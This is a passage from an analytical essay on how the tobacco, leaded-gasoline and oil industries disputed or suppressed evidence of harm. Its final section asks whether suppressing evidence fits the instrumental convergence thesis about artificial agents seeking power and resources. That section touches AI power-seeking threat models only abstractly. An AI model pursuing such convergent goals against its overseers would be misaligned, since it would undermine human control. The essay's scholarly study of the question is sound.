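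Kehoe's rule has some logic, since almost any new product might conceivably hurt someone, but it protects the public only if capable people are looking for the harm. Suppose a product is harmful and independent researchers have a one in ten chance of proving it in any given year. On average, the proof will take ten years. If the seller can reduce the chance to one in fifty, the average wait rises to fifty years, and the seller profits in the meantime. The historian Alan Loeb, whom Kitman quotes, observed that either outcome suited Ethyl. If the product was safe, the company had behaved responsibly, and if it wasn't, the public suffered the harm done during the delay.

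For about forty years, hardly anyone outside the industry studied the question. GM, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to start a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with Kehoe as its director, and the lead industry paid his salary for half a century. He was also Ethyl's chief medical consultant until 1958. In 1966 he told a Senate committee, accurately, that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

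Kehoe taught that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body gets rid of it about as fast as it comes in, and that it does no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. He based this partly on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead for months or years. He looked for symptoms a doctor could detect, a method that would miss a small loss of intelligence in a child. He also found plenty of lead in people with no special exposure to it, and concluded this was normal. Edsall had objected in 1925 that so much lead in the comparison group meant something was technically wrong. Later researchers found that the comparison group had already absorbed lead from a polluted environment, which made the exposed group's levels look less alarming.

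Kehoe thought lead paint was indefensible because small children put things in their mouths, and he broke with the paint makers over it. This suggests that he sincerely believed in his threshold, though his career depended on gasoline rather than paint. The companies could rely on a sincere scientist who agreed with them, rather than a dishonest one, if they made sure he had almost no competition.

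### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. After learning to keep it out, he realized that earlier scientists had mistaken contamination for natural levels of lead. In a 1965 paper he reported that people carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead and that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish its conclusions.

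Patterson said that Ethyl representatives visited him and tried to buy him out with research money. After he refused, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, did not renew his contracts, and members of Caltech's board pressed his superiors to dismiss him. He kept his job, and his later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments confirmed that the lead came largely from human activity.

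Patterson had shown that ordinary levels of lead were not natural, but not that they hurt anyone. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who studied children, supplied evidence of harm. Blood tests mainly reveal recent exposure, but teeth preserve a record of earlier exposure, so Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. They published their main results in 1979. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and behaved worse in school, though none had symptoms of lead poisoning. The official threshold for concern in the 1970s was 60 micrograms per deciliter of blood, about the level at which such symptoms appear.

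Critics could fairly ask whether lead was the cause, because poorer children tend to have more lead in their bodies and also score lower on tests for other reasons. Needleman's team had allowed for social class, and researchers in other countries found the same pattern. Lanphear and colleagues later pooled several of these studies in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*. They found IQ losses even in children whose blood lead never exceeded 7.5 micrograms per deciliter, and no sign of a safe threshold.

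Needleman's opponents also attacked his honesty. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and in 1991 the National Institutes of Health opened an inquiry that originated with a law firm representing Ethyl. Reviewers upheld his work both times. Needleman worried that his experience would discourage younger scientists, whose jobs were less secure, from investigating commercial products.

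### The American phase-out

The United States began removing lead from gasoline more because lead ruins catalytic converters than because of health research. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and GM chose to meet the requirement with catalytic converters. GM no longer shared in the profits from the lead additive, because it and Standard had sold Ethyl, the additive's maker, in 1962.

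In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead gradually. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm, and in 1974 a panel of appeals judges agreed. The full court reversed that decision in 1976 and held that a significant risk was enough, rejecting for gasoline the principle Kehoe had proposed in 1925.

The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline in the early 1980s. Joel Schwartz, an EPA economist whose superiors had asked him to study the effect on small refiners, instead studied lead levels in people's blood. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in gasoline fell by 50 percent and the average blood lead level fell by 37 percent. The EPA tightened the limit to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986. Congress's final ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

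### Estimates of the harm

The most widely quoted estimate comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They calculated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. They used blood lead measurements from 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. They sorted children into seven bands by blood lead and multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that earlier research associated with that band. For example, nearly 3 million people born between 1966 and 1975 had more than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. At an estimated loss of 7.4 points each, they account for about 22 million of the total.

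Blood lead was not measured nationally before 1976, so the researchers predicted earlier levels from gasoline sales, assuming that the relationship seen from 1976 to 1993 had also held before then. People born between 1966 and 1970 were the worst affected, losing an estimated 5.9 IQ points each, but the figures for their exposure are entirely predicted. The assumption is more plausible because blood lead also rose and fell with the use of leaded gasoline in other countries.

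The figure of 824 million lost IQ points covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes. About 90 percent of the lead in the air came from gasoline, according to a government estimate that Kitman cites, but people also swallow lead. In Schwartz's figures, blood lead fell by 37 percent when the lead in gasoline fell by half. If gasoline caused the whole drop, it accounted for roughly 74 percent of blood lead before the cut. The true share would be lower if other sources were also declining. Gasoline's share of the lost IQ points would probably be lower still. The first few micrograms do the most damage, so children with lead only from paint and pipes would still have suffered more than a quarter of the loss.

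Estimates for mental illness are less certain. In *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population*, McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025) attributed 151 million extra mental disorders to lead by 2015, explicitly assuming that the associations in earlier studies are causal. One person may have several of these disorders. The average shift in mental health was small, at 0.13 of a standard deviation. Reuben compared it to a "low-grade fever" in Duke University's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024).

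Popular Science's *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans’ mental health* points out that the researchers scaled up small studies and did not check the result against actual trends in mental health. One such study, *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits*, by Reuben and other colleagues, followed 579 New Zealanders for more than thirty years. According to MDedge, each extra 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in childhood was associated with an increase of 1.34 points on a scale of mental illness with a standard deviation of 15. An error in such a small effect becomes very large when researchers multiply it by the US population.

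Estimates of deaths differ far more. A 1985 EPA study estimated that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. Sixty years at that upper rate would total 300,000 deaths. Kovarik writes in The Conversation that leaded gasoline caused millions of premature deaths worldwide, but he doesn't explain how researchers reached that number. Kitman cites 400 deaths a year from lead across the Third World in the late 1980s, but also more than 800 infant deaths a year in Cairo alone, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Lead raises blood pressure, but so do many other things, and a doctor can't tell which heart attacks would have happened anyway. Estimates of deaths therefore depend on how strongly each researcher assumes lead affects the heart, and they are much less well established than the loss of intelligence.

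### Selling lead abroad

As American sales fell, the makers of the additive relied more on poorer countries. In 1996, 93 percent of the gasoline sold in Africa still contained lead. The World Bank called for a worldwide phase-out that year and estimated that the United States had saved more than ten dollars for every dollar it spent on the change. A spokesman for Associated Octel, the British company that had become the largest producer, told Kitman that it advised refiners that there was "no need to rush".

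Octel, which later changed its name to Innospec, also paid officials to keep buying the additive. The SEC, the US regulator of financial markets, alleged that the company routinely paid bribes to sell it in Iraq and Indonesia from 2000 to 2007, while clean air laws were reducing its sales elsewhere. Stanford University's record of the case lists about $6.3 million in bribes paid and $2.9 million promised, in return for contracts that earned $60.1 million in profit.

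In March 2010 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and Britain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* lists the American charges, which also included breaking the embargo against Cuba. According to The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes*, the British judge called the British share of the penalty "wholly inadequate", but he did not want to bankrupt the company and hurt innocent employees. The full settlement was $40.2 million, about $20 million less than the profit on the contracts.

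Individual managers fared worse. The Serious Fraud Office's *Four sentenced for role in Innospec corruption* (2014) reports that Dennis Kerrison, Octel's former chief executive, was sentenced to four years in prison, which an appeals court later cut to three. Two other men went to prison and a fourth received a suspended sentence.

Octel's bribes are stronger evidence of indifference than anything from the 1920s. Midgley could say in 1923 that nobody had measured the danger from exhaust, but by 2000 Needleman's findings were two decades old and most rich countries had acted on them. Octel's managers may have persuaded themselves that the harm was unproven, as the company's spokesman maintained. But they paid millions to keep governments from switching to a safer fuel, and they did it for the contracts, since the harm was of no use to them.

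Indonesia stopped needing the additive in 2005. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

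## Fossil fuel companies and a harm spread over the world and over decades

Cars that burned leaded gasoline also emitted carbon dioxide. Lead did much of its harm close to the road, but carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and keeps warming the planet for centuries. The driver who burns the fuel bears only a tiny share of the damage, and most of the other people harmed never dealt with the company that sold the fuel.

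### What the companies knew

The American Petroleum Institute heard warnings about global warming in the 1950s and had paid for research on it by the end of the 1960s. According to *Early warnings and emerging accountability* (Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta, 2021), that research indicated that burning ever more fossil fuel would cause significant warming by 2000 and harm societies around the world. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers gave a similar warning in 1965, and the institute's president mentioned their report in a speech at the institute's annual meeting.

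Bonneuil and colleagues also searched the archives of the French oil company Total and found that its magazine had published an article by François Durand-Dastès, a climate specialist, in 1971. He predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million around 2010. It reached that level in 2015. He thought the resulting warming might melt part of the polar ice, with "catastrophic consequences". Total's chief executive signed the foreword to the issue, but that doesn't show that the article influenced any decision. Five years later Total was helping to develop a coal mine in South Africa. From 1972 to 1988 the magazines of Total and of Elf, a French rival it later absorbed, never mentioned climate change.

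Exxon's managers received more direct warnings. In July 1977 the company scientist James Black told its management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. According to a 1979 internal study, the most widely held theory was that fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In 1982 Exxon staff circulated a briefing widely among management. Their best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They didn't expect the warming to be detectable before 1995 and noted that the effects might be irreversible once they were measurable.

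Shell had commissioned private research by 1981, and a confidential Shell report warned in 1988 that it might be too late to act by the time warming became detectable. This reasoning undermines Kehoe's rule of waiting for proof of harm. Refiners could stop adding lead once they had proof, and blood lead fell within a few years, but carbon dioxide already in the air stays there.

Exxon shared its concerns with other oil companies at an industry meeting in Houston in 1984, according to Bernard Tramier, then Elf's environmental director. Two years later Tramier told Elf's executive committee that warming was certain, but its size was not. He added that people were already proposing to tax fossil fuels, so the industry would have to "prepare to defend itself". A 1983 report by Mobil's staff had similarly raised the possibility of both flooded coastal cities and restrictions on fossil fuels. A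 company indifferent to the harm would take an interest in warming because it threatened business, though a worried environmental director might also have stressed that threat to get his superiors' attention.

### How accurate Exxon's projections were

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked Exxon's forecasts against what happened. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 12 documents that forecast temperatures over time along with the carbon dioxide levels behind them. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were papers published between 1985 and 2003. These documents contained 16 projections. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

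For each projection, Supran and colleagues compared the forecast rate of warming with the observed rate, from the year of publication to 2019 or the end of the forecast, whichever came first. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the two rates was within the statistical margin of error.

A model can pass this test by luck if it assumes too much carbon dioxide and too weak a response to it. The paper therefore also compared the amount of warming for a given change in radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. Some of the 16 projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, so the paper repeated the count, treating each graph or table as one forecast.

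| Test | Accurate, out of 16 projections | Accurate, out of 12 graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming for a given change in forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming the temperature won't change. The company's projections averaged 67 percent and the independent ones 69 percent. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on warming over time.

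The share of accurate projections is a rough measure, because a forecast with wide error bars is more likely to count as accurate than a precise one. One of Exxon's own projections from 1982 narrowly failed this accuracy test, although its skill score was 82 percent. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming.

A forecast that turned out to be right doesn't show that its readers were sure of it at the time. The highest estimate in the 1982 briefing was more than twice the lowest. But the range didn't include zero, and company scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. Their margins of error were about as wide as those of academic scientists, so Exxon's managers were no more ignorant than the leading experts of the day.

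The scientists also got some of the practical implications right. In documents from 1979 to 1985, they typically expected human-caused warming to be detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced a detection in 1995. In five studies, company scientists estimated how much more carbon people could emit this century without causing dangerous warming. Their estimates ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes, compared with 442 to 651 billion in recent estimates. Such a limit implies that companies may have to leave some of their oil in the ground. Supran and colleagues found no sign that the company told its investors about it.

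### What the companies told the public

In a 1988 internal memo, an Exxon employee set out a public relations strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. Lee Raymond, the company's chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists didn't understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, measured the gap between such statements and the company's research. They sorted 187 documents by whether the writers accepted that climate change was real and caused by people. The writers accepted this in 83 percent of the scientific papers and 80 percent of the internal documents that took a position. The study also covered "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of editorials, which Mobil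 and later ExxonMobil ran in *The New York Times*. Among the advertorials that took a position, the writers accepted human-caused climate change in 12 percent and expressed doubt in 81 percent (21 out of 26).

The 80 percent figure depends on a rule about dates. Supran and Oreskes set aside doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether the planet was warming, and doubts expressed up to 1995 about whether people were the cause, because they considered such doubts reasonable at the time. Nearly all the internal documents are that old. Without the rule, only 3 of 18 internal documents plainly accept human-caused warming, while 11 mix acceptance with doubt and 4 express only doubt. The company's staff were therefore more hesitant in private than the 80 percent figure suggests. The internal documents still differ from the advertisements, which left out the acceptance and kept the doubt. Many of the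 advertisements also ran after the scientific position had become firmer. Supran and Oreskes counted nine from 1997 alone that promoted doubt.

In a 2000 advertisement headed "Unsettled Science", ExxonMobil used a graph of past surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had reconstructed the temperatures, called this "very misleading", since one patch of ocean doesn't represent the planet.

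Exxon also coordinated the industry abroad through IPIECA, an international association of oil companies. Duane LeVine, the Exxon manager who led IPIECA's working group on climate change, advised member companies in 1989 to stress the gaps in the science, the need for more research and the cost of acting. The group wanted governments to put off significant controls until research had clearly confirmed that the climate was changing, even though Exxon staff had warned in 1982 that by the time such proof arrived, it might be too late to act.

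The Global Climate Coalition, which American companies and trade associations formed in 1989, publicly disputed climate science. A primer that a Mobil scientist helped write for the coalition in 1995 described as unconvincing the arguments of contrarians who denied that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. After governments agreed to cut emissions at Kyoto in 1997, the American Petroleum Institute brought together a team from companies and think tanks to plan a publicity campaign. In a draft plan that leaked in 1998, the team defined victory as the point when average citizens recognized uncertainties in the science.

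This doubt served a different purpose from the doubt tobacco companies spread. A smoker who believes the evidence has a strong personal reason to quit, but a driver who believes the evidence on climate change still has to get to work, and using less gasoline would make no noticeable difference to the weather he lives through. Oil companies therefore had much more to fear from well-informed governments than from well-informed customers.

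In the early 1990s the European Commission proposed a tax on energy and carbon, the kind of remedy Pigou had in mind for factory smoke. Elf's records show that in 1993 Francis Girault, its head of strategy, proposed promoting the idea that "there are scientific doubts about the greenhouse effect" and supporting well-known scientists who would help the company's case. Elf also lobbied ministers through what Girault called "hidden direct contacts". In 1994 its managers estimated that a carbon tax would cost the company about 4 billion francs a year, and they noted with satisfaction that the industry had been effective in stopping it.

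Some companies later gave up open denial. BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition around the time of the Kyoto conference, and a senior Shell employee later explained that Shell hadn't wanted to end up like the tobacco companies, "trapped in all their lies". In 1997 Elf promised to cut its own emissions by 15 percent by 2010. Its chief executive said that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide cost 30 francs in Guinea and 230 in France, so the company could choose the cheap cuts. The promise covered emissions from Elf's own operations but not from the fuel it sold. A company might have made this promise because it cared a little about the climate or because it cared only about its reputation.

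### The companies' reply

ExxonMobil denies that it suppressed research. It points to more than 50 scientific papers that its staff published from 1983 onward, and says that critics rely on "deliberately cherry-picked statements" from its files. Its principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, contributed to the IPCC's reports. Supran and Oreskes accept much of this defense. They agree that the company's papers and internal documents reflected the science of the time, including its real uncertainties, but they object to what the company told the public. So ExxonMobil did not hide its findings the way the tobacco companies hid theirs. Anyone with access to a university library could read them, but far fewer people did than read *The New York Times*.

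In a comment on the 2017 study, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup also objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3 percent of the company's advertorials and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered the first objection by reviewing 1,448 advertisements. No more than 4 percent took any position on human-caused warming, and adding the ones they had missed to their analysis strengthened their result.

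Swarup's second, more interesting objection is that Exxon did the best-known early research, but Mobil ran the large advertising campaign of the 1990s. If Mobil had known nothing of the science, neither company would have said one thing in private and another in public. But Mobil had its 1983 report, and one of its scientists worked on the 1995 primer. Exxon also had its own strategy of emphasizing uncertainty.

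Both sides have an interest in the outcome. ExxonMobil paid for a critical review of the 2017 study, and Swarup cited that review without mentioning the payment. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for part of their study.

ExxonMobil won its most important court victory in 2019, in a lawsuit by New York's attorney general that accused it of defrauding investors. The state argued that the company told investors it planned for one cost of future climate regulation but used a lower cost internally. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, this was the first climate case against the company to reach trial, and the state sought as much as $1.6 billion. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He was not asked to decide,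 and did not decide, whether ExxonMobil had misled the public about climate science. He also wrote that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

### Dividing the damage among companies

Jha could estimate the deaths from smoking by comparing smokers with nonsmokers. There is no real world without an oil industry to compare with ours, so Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, use simulated ones. They first run a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without one company's. The difference is the warming that would not have happened without that company's emissions. Next they use 80 simulations from more detailed models to work out how much that warming raised the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally they apply a relationship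 between extreme heat and economic growth that they had estimated from past data. In the tropics, a rise of 1°C on the five hottest days reduces a region's growth that year by more than a percentage point. The effect is much smaller in temperate regions, and they assume that economies recover after two or three years.

They repeat the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions to get a range. The table gives the losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020.

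| Company | Owner | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | State | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | State | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | Investors | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | Investors | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | Investors | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 producers studied | Both | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

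The tropics lost the most, though people there have done least to cause the warming. The method is less reliable for single events. Callahan and Mankin estimate that Chevron's emissions cost the United States $28.8 billion in the 2012 heat wave, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 Russian heat wave, the range runs from a small gain to a loss of nearly $8 billion.

The answer also depends on when the count begins. A company that produced 5 percent of the world's emissions would be responsible for $4.2 trillion in losses if the count started in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it started in 1977, the year of Exxon's earliest known projection, and $2.5 trillion if it started in 1990. Science can't settle which date is fair. Someone who thinks a company is to blame only for what it did knowingly would choose one of the later dates.

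The study covers only damage from heat. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes that people in North Carolina could not easily use the study to claim for flooding and wind damage from Hurricane Helene. Including other kinds of damage would probably raise the total.

RealClearWire's *More Climate Litigation Silliness From Academia* (2025) objects that the study ignores emissions from developing countries, notably China, which produces about a third of the world's energy-related greenhouse gases. Every run of the model includes the rest of the world's emissions, so the objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it does matter for assigning blame. If a Chinese driver burns Saudi oil, one could attribute the same tonne of carbon dioxide to the driver, to China or to Saudi Aramco. Everett and Tomb (2025), in *The Faux Science of Outlawing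 Fossil Fuels*, complain that Callahan and Mankin simply accept that carbon dioxide causes catastrophic warming. Callahan and Mankin's method assumes only that it causes warming, which Exxon's scientists also believed.

A more serious problem is that the simulations remove a company's emissions but leave everything else unchanged, including the oil trade. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would have sold some of the oil it sold. The $1.98 trillion is therefore the damage from the carbon in Chevron's products, and a world without Chevron would have avoided less than that.

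### Whether one company's restraint would have helped

The same difficulty makes it hard to judge the companies' motives from their continued sales. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a company that makes $10 of profit on each barrel leaves some oil in the ground, the profit it gives up for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevents depends on how much of that oil its rivals replace.

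| Share of the oil that rivals replace | Profit given up per tonne prevented |
|---|---|
| None | $23 |
| Half | $47 |
| Four-fifths | $116 |
| Nine-tenths | $233 |

In 2023 the EPA estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage over time. A company that counted all of that damage would leave the oil in the ground in the first three cases and sell it in the last, while an indifferent company would sell it in all four. So if rivals would have replaced nearly all the oil, continued sales don't distinguish an indifferent company from one that cared a great deal. Proctor's calculation for cigarettes has the same weakness, but the value of a life was high enough that the conclusion still held.

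State ownership makes it more likely that other producers would have replaced any output private firms cut. In Callahan and Mankin's estimates, state-owned producers caused about half of the $28 trillion in losses. Governments may want their companies to provide revenue, jobs or influence over other countries, so they might well have expanded production in response.

Fossil fuels also brought enormous benefits. Coal, oil and gas heated homes, moved food and powered most of modern industry, whereas cigarettes gave smokers pleasure and lead made gasoline somewhat cheaper and better. Callahan and Mankin acknowledge this "immense prosperity" but leave it out of their calculations, partly because buyers have already paid the companies for it. They compare the companies to a drug maker that fails to warn of side effects and can't use the drug's benefits as an excuse. The comparison is imperfect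 because a patient gets both the benefits and the side effects, while the worst losses from heat fall on people who have used little fuel.

Neth's distinction between two kinds of loss applies to fossil fuels. The world may be far better off than it would have been without them, and still much worse off than if it had used less of them and replaced them sooner. Critics think Exxon should have told the public what it knew and let governments decide how quickly to change, but few think it should have closed in 1982.

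The benefits of fuel and the threat of replacement do little to justify the campaign against regulation. A company that wanted to cut emissions but feared losing sales to its rivals should have welcomed a tax that applied to all of them. Elf objected in 1992 that the European tax would burden only European industry. But Girault also counted it as a success that the UN agreement reached in Rio that year was weak, and that agreement was meant to cover the whole world. An executive who sincerely believed that a global limit would cost more than it was worth could have argued that without telling people that the science was in doubt.

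### The courts in late 2026

Few climate lawsuits of any kind had succeeded by May 2025, and none had made a defendant pay damages for harm (Insurance Journal, 2025). American cities, counties and states continue to sue, generally arguing that companies deceived the public about climate change and should help pay for the consequences. In *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*, Yoder (2026) counted scores of cases moving toward trial, including one over a death in a heat wave.

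The future of many of these climate lawsuits depends on the US Supreme Court. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil under state law for the local costs of climate change. The companies say the Constitution and the Clean Air Act override such claims, according to Drugmand (2026), in *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court*. Boulder disagrees and says the Court should not be hearing the case at this stage. The Trump administration sided with the companies, according to Thakore and Kim (2026), in *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reported that the justices seemed divided at the hearing on October 5, 2026. They had not announced a decision by early December. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil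 Companies*, expects the ruling to affect more than two dozen similar cases. The ruling will concern whether state courts can hear these cases, not whether the companies lied.

Meanwhile, other cases are moving ahead. On November 2 an Oregon judge rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit by Multnomah County, which includes Portland. The county is seeking more than $51 billion for harms that include the 2021 heat wave, and its claims include negligence, fraud and trespass (Multnomah County, 2026). The judge decided only that the case can proceed. Kusnetz (2026) reported in October, in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, that the Massachusetts attorney general had filed previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

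Some states, starting with Vermont, have passed laws to charge the companies directly. Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again* reports that a second federal judge has ruled that New York overstepped its authority with its version.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held unanimously in an advisory opinion that countries have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, including by regulating the companies under their control. A country that fails in this duty, for instance by subsidizing fossil fuels or licensing new exploration, may be breaking international law and may owe compensation to countries it has harmed. The opinion isn't binding and concerns the duties of governments, so it gives nobody a claim for compensation against a company like ExxonMobil. It most directly affects governments that own oil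 companies.

Even if Multnomah County wins everything it seeks, the prospect of such a lawsuit could have done little to deter Exxon when its scientists gave their warnings. At the 9.8 percent discount rate that Shapira and Zingales applied to DuPont, $51 billion paid in 2026 would have been worth about $830 million in 1982. Exxon would share that cost with many other defendants, and in 1982 executives had little reason to expect that anyone would ever demand the money.

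## Is suppressing evidence a case of instrumental convergence?

Cigarette makers, leaded gasoline makers and oil companies all tried to stop evidence of harm from leading to action, and they didn't have to want the harm to do so. Evidence of harm tends to bring regulation, which threatens profit, so a company that wants profit has a reason to hide or dispute the evidence. That makes suppression an instrumental goal. But according to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. These three industries all wanted money, so their behavior may not support this broader claim.

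### What suppression is worth

The argument can fail at several points. A rule may cost the company little, officials may ignore the evidence, or hiding it may cost more than it saves. A company may also care enough about honesty, or about the people it hurts, to give up the savings.

The sums at stake can be large, however. For the earlier firm that does $40 of harm with each unit, a charge of $40 a unit would reduce output from 100 units to 60 and yearly profit from $5,000 to $1,800. The firm would therefore pay up to $3,200 a year to delay the charge, while society as a whole would gain only $800 a year from it. Of the firm's $3,200 loss, $2,400 would go to the state.

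Other rules give the firm more or less reason to resist.

| Rule | Firm's yearly profit | Most it would pay a year to prevent the rule | Yearly gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 60 units | $4,200 | $800 | $800 |
| Charge of $40 a unit | $1,800 | $3,200 | $800 |
| The same charge, but a $1 filter removes the harm and the charge | About $4,900 | About $100 | About $3,900 |
| Ban | Nothing | $5,000 | A loss of $1,000 |

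The firm would pay four times as much to stop the charge as to stop the limit, though both reduce its output to 60 units. If it can buy a cheap filter, it has almost no reason to resist, even though society gains most in that case. So suppression is worth most to companies that can't remove the harm cheaply. Tobacco and oil companies are examples, because burning tobacco makes tar and burning oil makes carbon dioxide. GM could have used ethanol instead of lead, but it would have earned nothing by doing so.

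A firm can resist a charge without being indifferent to harm. A firm that counted each dollar of harm as a dollar of its own loss would make only 60 units even without a rule. It would still pay up to $1,600 a year to avoid the charge, because the charge would make it pay for harm it had already taken into account. But it would pay nothing to avoid a limit of 60 units, whereas an indifferent firm would pay $800.

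A campaign against the evidence can be worth paying for even if it may fail. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of the charge from one in ten to one in fifty, as in the example of Kehoe's rule. The firm can then expect to wait 50 years instead of 10, and the extra 40 years are worth $128,000 if it doesn't discount the future. It could therefore spend up to $2,560 a year on the campaign over those 50 years.

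The risk of exposure matters only if the penalty is large. If a campaign costs $1,000 a year, reliably holds off the charge and has a one in ten chance of being exposed each year, it pays unless the penalty exceeds $22,000, more than four years of the firm's full profit. In the American tobacco case, Judge Kessler found a fraud that had lasted decades but could not make the companies give up any of their past profits.

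### How well suppression fits the lists

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists hiding evidence as a convergent goal, so it has to count as a means to one they do list, most likely acquiring resources. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot sets out to get money because it could then buy chess books and hire tutors. Similarly, a company that delays regulation by hiding evidence keeps money it can use for almost anything.

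The goal of survival fits these cases less closely. Tobacco executives did think that public opinion about secondhand smoke might decide whether their industry survived. But most of the rules that companies fought would have reduced their profits without closing them down. Elf, for example, could have paid a carbon tax and kept selling oil. GM defended leaded gasoline only while it shared in the profits, as one would expect of an instrumental goal, and later helped to end its use.

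Suppressing evidence is a poor example of protecting a final goal. Omohundro (2008) expected almost all systems to protect their goals from modification, but a charge on pollution doesn't modify a company's goal. The company still maximizes profit, but with a different output. A closer parallel would be a company that fought a law requiring its directors to weigh injuries for their own sake.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) includes information among the proposed convergent goals, so the theory predicts that companies will seek it. The cigarette companies did, studying nicotine closely while confusing everyone else about it. But companies sometimes avoided information, as when DuPont's executives put off research on C8. A company may prefer not to know something that a court could hold against it, as Pentalpha did with its copied fryer.

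### Bodies that don't seek profit

Bostrom claims that the convergent goals are useful for many final goals and in many situations. The tobacco, lead and oil companies had different products, victims and critics, so their records show that suppressing evidence is useful in a range of situations. They are much weaker evidence that it is useful for many final goals, because all three industries did it to protect revenue. This is true even if Stross is right that companies have various final goals and need revenue to reach them.

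In principle, the argument doesn't require a profit motive. Suppose a charity ran the firm's factory and wanted to supply as many units as possible without losing money. It would make 200 units and do $8,000 of harm, twice as much as the firm. If the charity ignored the harm, a limit of 60 units would interfere with its goal even more than with the firm's.

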